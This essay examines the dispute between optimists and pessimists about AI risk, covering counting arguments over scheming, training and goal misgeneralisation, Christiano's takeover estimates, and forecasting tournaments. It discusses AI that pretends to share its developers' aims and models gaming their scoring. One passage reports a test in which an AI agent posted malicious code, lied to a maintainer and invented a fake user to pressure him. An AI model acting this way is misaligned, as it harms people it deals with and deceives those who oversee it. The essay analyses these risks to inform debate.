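When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, people often disagree about whether the warning was wrong or helped prevent the disaster. Before 2000, programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Programmers had found and fixed many real faults, but countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious problems. This suggests some of the spending was unnecessary, although those countries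 also relied less on computers and could use software that others had already repaired.

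## The dispute between optimists and pessimists about AI risk

Unlike arguments about the Y2K computer warnings after 1 January 2000, the argument over whether advanced AI will escape human control has to take place before anyone knows the outcome, and each side often attributes the other's forecasts to temperament. In November 2017 Carlos Moedas, then the EU's research commissioner, told a European Parliament technology panel that what people find when they look into AI is "astonishingly pessimistic", according to Science Business' *Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Six years later, von Wendt suspected that a hopeful outlook had influenced Belrose and Pope, who put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, complained that personal attacks were becoming more common on both sides.

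The charge is roughly this:

1. My opponents hold their view because of their temperament.
2. Views that come from temperament are unreliable.
3. I can therefore discount my opponents' view.

### Gloomy about everything, or only about AI

If a gloomy disposition explains someone's forecasts about AI, she should be gloomy about other subjects too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares respond in *Are you just pessimistic?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they are much more hopeful than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering, new drugs and many other technologies. They also say they worry somewhat less than most people about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios, and that they expect a wonderful future if humanity avoids wiping itself out.

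If this is accurate, general pessimism can't explain their view of AI, and they are exceptions to the pattern in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where people who thought AI more dangerous also tended to fear other catastrophes more. But this is how they describe themselves, and nobody has checked it by scoring their forecasts. Forecasts of how many reactors open or how many drugs pass their trials would be a better check. Someone can also be biased about a single subject, as the football fans were about their own teams. People who have spent twenty years warning about AI or building it have some reason to want to be right.

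Belrose made a different charge in her exchange with von Wendt, that AI safety experts are self-selected to be pessimistic. This is probably true, but the selection could happen even if temperament played no part. Suppose 100 people study the question honestly. Fifty put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, thirty at 10% and twenty at 50%, for an average of 14%. If everyone in the 50% group and half of the 10% group go into safety research, the average among safety researchers will be 33%. If AI companies hire their engineers from the 2% group, those engineers' average will be 2%. Neither average is a good guide to what the 100 people concluded.

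Even when temperament explains why someone holds a view, it is a weaker reason to reject the view than people suppose. If a cheerful researcher would call AI safe 90% of the time when it is safe and 60% of the time when it isn't, her saying so should multiply the odds that it is safe by only 1.5. But if she also gives an argument about how training works, her cheerfulness has no bearing on whether the argument is sound. Discounting her opinion only returns a listener to what he would have thought without it, and gives him no reason to adopt the opposite view.

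### Eight purple whales

Someone who distrusts both camps may decide that the truth is probably in the middle. The European Parliament's technology panel came close to this view after an October 2017 workshop, writing that any single rational position would be more nuanced than "unbridled optimism or crippling fear" (STOA, 2017).

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against this kind of reasoning with an example. If someone predicted that in 200 years there would be exactly eight whales, all purple, one writer could fill a book with stories of how this came about, and another could fill a book with stories in which it didn't. Nobody should conclude from this that the chance is around 50%, because the prediction is far too specific to come true unless something powerful is steering the world towards it.

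They think the same is true of a good future with superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human. They argue that researchers are trying to build such AI and will probably succeed, that current methods give people very little control over which outcomes it will pursue, and that most of the outcomes it could pursue are bad for us. They conclude that all hopeful stories depend on the future following one narrow path.

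Yudkowsky and Soares are right that counting stories can't give us a probability, and this applies to frightening stories as much as to hopeful ones. Their comparison with whales is weaker, because nobody is trying to produce eight purple whales, whereas AI companies are trying to produce AI that is good for people. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for an outcome that powerful forces are aiming at, so their conclusion depends on the claim that the companies can't aim well enough.

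How narrow a target looks also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. "People survive and do well" covers an enormous number of futures, which someone could list separately while treating "AI kills everyone" as a single item. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of counting arguments: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X, unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Most of the dispute is about whether training provides that reason.

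Suppose 999 of every 1,000 goals an AI could have would be disastrous. If training were equally likely to produce each possible goal, the chance of a good one would be 0.1%. With the same mix of goals, the chance would be about 91% if training were 10,000 times as likely to produce a given good goal as a given bad one, and about 1% if it were only ten times as likely.

### What training selects for

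Belrose and Pope made this objection in detail in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They were responding to an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to pursue its own. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still behave well in training, while an honest AI needs fairly specific goals. There are therefore more possible schemers than honest AIs, so one might expect training to produce a schemer.

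They reply that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion in another case. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers by showing it 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every mathematical function that gets those 992 right gets nearly all the others wrong, so by counting, the network should have memorised its examples and failed on everything else. In fact such networks do learn to solve new problems. Networks can also represent the bad functions, since Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoids such networks even though they exist close by.

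Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The results depend on how one lists the possibilities. For example, someone who lists only "it happens" and "it doesn't" gets 50% for everything. Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a separate inner goal. In their view, it has learned patterns of behaviour, some of which people describe as goals. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, drew on a draft of the essay for a similar critique, and worried that people were lobbying in Washington based on unsound arguments.

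Yudkowsky and Soares would probably answer that they never assumed training picks goals at random. They would say that it selects for good performance in training, which many different goals can produce, and that the differences between those goals matter only later, when the AI has options it never had before. Lauro Langosco and colleagues found a small example of this when they trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin after training, the program often ran to the right-hand end anyway. But the problem shrank greatly when they moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, so a developer who foresees the confusion can train it away.

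The addition example is less reassuring than it looks, because the new problems were the same kind as those the network trained on. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that networks also do well on test data fairly different from their training data, but an AI that could take over a data centre would face a situation much less like its training. Overfitting, in which a network memorises examples without learning the pattern, was also a common problem that engineers learned to avoid through years of trial and error, and they may get fewer tries with scheming.

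Belrose and Pope seem to have shown that counting alone can't make disaster nearly certain. They also conclude that, once people give up the principle of indifference, there is "very little reason left" to worry about scheming. That doesn't follow so easily, because a low estimate needs its own evidence about what training favours, not just the refutation of an argument for danger. Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the counting argument, on which scheming deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

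### What the optimists expect

Belrose and Pope argue for optimism on the grounds that developers have far more control over an AI than anyone has over a person. Developers can directly adjust every number in a network and run the same AI through thousands of controlled experiments. Belrose has said this applies to most systems trained by such methods, even those quite unlike today's chatbots. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replies that people can probably work out what is happening inside these networks, but would first learn how to make them more capable and only later how to align them. Understanding would then help only if developers stopped improving the systems in the meantime.

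*An Explication of Alignment Optimism* (2026) gives a more modest reason for hope. It grants that a chatbot's good behavior is weak evidence about what a much more capable AI would do after long training to achieve goals. But the first AI to transform the economy could still be "really dumb" in many ways, because if progress is gradual, it will be only just capable enough to do so. According to the essay, MIRI doubted that AI could be this useful without also having dangerous abilities, and the essay argues that language models are evidence against that view. People could then use these limited systems to help with alignment research before anyone builds more dangerous ones.

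In the discussion below the essay, the writer agreed that a 50% chance of doom "seems totally reasonable", so this optimist's estimate is about fifty times Belrose and Pope's. The writer also conceded that the reason for hope weakens as companies train models more by rewarding results and less by having them imitate people. One reader answered that most of the risk comes from the far more powerful systems that would follow a few years later. Another pointed out that MIRI had set out to list everything that might go wrong, as security engineers do, so things were always likely to turn out better than the list suggested.

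Some people who think the danger from AI is very great still argue against being nearly certain of disaster. People who warn about AI often stress that breakthroughs can feel decades away just before they happen, as flight did to Wilbur Wright in 1901, but this is also true of breakthroughs in safety. AI safety had only around 150 full-time technical researchers in about 2022, so slow progress up to then didn't show that the problem was hopeless. However, large fields often produce fewer new ideas than small ones. Safety research also has a deadline that capability research doesn't, because a safety breakthrough won't help if the dangerous system comes first.

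This argument is compatible with a high estimate of the probability of doom, but it makes extreme estimates hard to defend. Going from 95% to 99.9% raises the odds of doom from 19:1 to 999:1. To justify that increase, a forecaster needs evidence that is more than fifty times as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one, and general reasons to worry aren't that strong.

### Which mistake would be worse

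Von Wendt argued against AI optimism mainly because of what could be lost if the optimists were wrong. He had written three books that no publisher wanted before his fourth became a bestseller, and he had founded four companies, none of them very successful. He thought his optimism had served him well because he always limited what he could lose. By the same reasoning, he was happy for researchers to be hopeful about a safety method that was unlikely to work, since they would lose only their time, but he objected to optimism about racing to build AGI because failure could mean losing everything.

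This is sensible advice about what to do, but it doesn't show that 1% is the wrong estimate. Von Wendt also assumed that people could get most of the benefits of AI in safer ways, and someone who expects AI to cure diseases soon will see more harm in waiting.

In 2024, Häggström still held his 2017 view that people shouldn't bias their estimates toward optimism or pessimism. But since every judgement about AI is uncertain, he asked which error would do more harm. Too much optimism could lead companies to release unsafe systems, and too much pessimism could lead researchers and the public to give up.

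Häggström had once worried that Yudkowsky's bleak essays of 2022 would demoralise the people working on alignment. A chart by Chris Olah changed his mind. It showed how hard alignment might be on a scale from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to P versus NP and impossible. Häggström reasoned that everyone should spread their probability over this scale, and that they can do that well only if experts report what they think. If Yudkowsky believed the problem was extremely hard and pretended otherwise, a company might trust an AI that had only seemed safe in the laboratory. Häggström thought Yudkowsky was overconfident but right to state his view.

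Häggström also separated pessimism about solving alignment from pessimism about whether people can agree not to build dangerous AI. The second kind can be self-fulfilling, because a country that expects its rivals to race has less reason to hold back. He was therefore alarmed by *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 report by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was hopeful about alignment but thought China would never hold back unless the United States was far ahead. Two people with the same overall estimate of the risk could want opposite policies if one doubts that engineers can solve alignment and the other doubts that foreign governments will hold back.

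### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In 2019 researchers collecting reasons for optimism about AI interviewed him as one of the field's relative optimists. One of his reasons was that people would probably fix problems as they came up.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals with nobody able to stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview published a week later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10%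 than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies take no precautions that slow them down. He was speaking for himself, not for the board.

His reasons concern how AI is trained and how fast it is advancing, and have little to do with mood. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his argument that training rewards AI for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. His example was a UK AI Security Institute test in which an AI agent posted malicious code to a real software project. When the project's maintainer got in the way, the agent lied and invented a second user to pressure him. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) adds that hundreds of recent mathematical results by AI helped change his view of how fast AI is advancing.

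Christiano also thinks companies will find it hard to slow down once they see trouble, because their security is too weak to stop a rival from stealing their methods and racing ahead. He adds that their risk assessments may not catch the problem in time. He wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he expects to take months. Häggström found this persuasive and wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that he was again shortening his estimate of how long people have.

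He used to be a relative optimist, which is some evidence against explaining his current view by a fixed temperament, though it doesn't make his number right. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover needs superintelligence, then a risk above 10% at full speed implies a chance above 30% that superintelligence would lead to a takeover. People can dispute each of those figures separately, and they will know fairly soon whether superintelligence has arrived.

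### Scoring a forecast of something that happens once

No record of outcomes can show whether Christiano's 10% estimate is well calibrated, since a takeover would happen at most once and might leave nobody to record it. A year without a takeover would be only weak evidence against his estimate. Such a year has a 90% chance if he is right and a 99% chance if a sceptic who says 1% is right, so someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour the sceptic by 52% to 48%.

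*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions whether a single probability is the right way to express such a risk. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6. Giving both figures shows how much of the uncertainty comes from chance and how much from ignorance. CSET thinks ignorance accounts for more of the uncertainty about AI. A range avoids the false precision of a figure like 10%, but a very wide range is hard to prove wrong.

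People can score forecasts of nearer events that the two sides expect to go differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find such events. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the worried group, so it wasn't a random sample of experts. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

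| | Sceptics (median) | Worried group (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Neither side moved much towards the other. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to the risk after GPT-4 was released. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

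The two groups disagreed more about how quickly the world would change and what counts as evidence. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. Some sceptics found even their own estimates alarmingly high, and one thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance.

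The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do such things as copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. To show what a fairly useful crux looks like, the institute gives the example of a worried person who starts at 25%. She thinks a certain reassuring event has a 20% chance. Her risk would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't:

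0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The event would change her mind a great deal, but she doesn't expect it to happen. This is partly why learning the answer to any single question would close little of the gap on average. If both sides expected some result to bring their views together, their views would already be closer.

The institute noticed possible differences in personality. The sceptics met more deadlines and answered more emails, which suggests conscientiousness, and some reviewers guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences. Neither trait is the same as optimism or pessimism. Participants also said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds, which could be deference or a reasonable response to people they trust.

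It isn't unusual for adversarial collaborations to end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 study of scientists who had worked with their opponents, found that about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Unlike the optimists and pessimists about AI risk, those scientists could run experiments on the question itself.

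### Naming results in advance

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. The objection has some force, because they expect disaster only once AI is much more powerful, so good behavior before then fits their view. But optimists can also explain away awkward results. The agent in the British test lied to people and invented a supporter. Since neither side had said beforehand what such an incident would mean, a pessimist can call it an early sign of scheming, and an optimist can answer that the agent was doing its assigned task badly and had no secret aim.

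Conditional forecasts make it harder to tell which side is right. Suppose a company may adopt a new safety method, and both sides forecast what will happen if it does. The pessimist gives an 80% chance that the new models will still lie to their overseers in at least 5% of tests designed to tempt them, and the optimist gives 20%. If the company uses the method and the rate comes out at 1%, the optimist had given a rate below 5% four times the probability that the pessimist had. If the company never uses the method, they cancel the forecasts. They also need to agree in advance whether a test counts if the model realises it is being tested. Otherwise, the pessimist can say afterwards that the model was honest only because it knew.

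Most of the institute's questions will have answers in 2030, and they will show which group better understood the AI of that decade. It is less certain that this group will deserve more trust about 2100, because short-run accuracy has so far had almost no connection with people's views on long-run risk. A sceptic could be right about every test through 2030 because progress was slow, and still be wrong about what happens when AI overtakes us.
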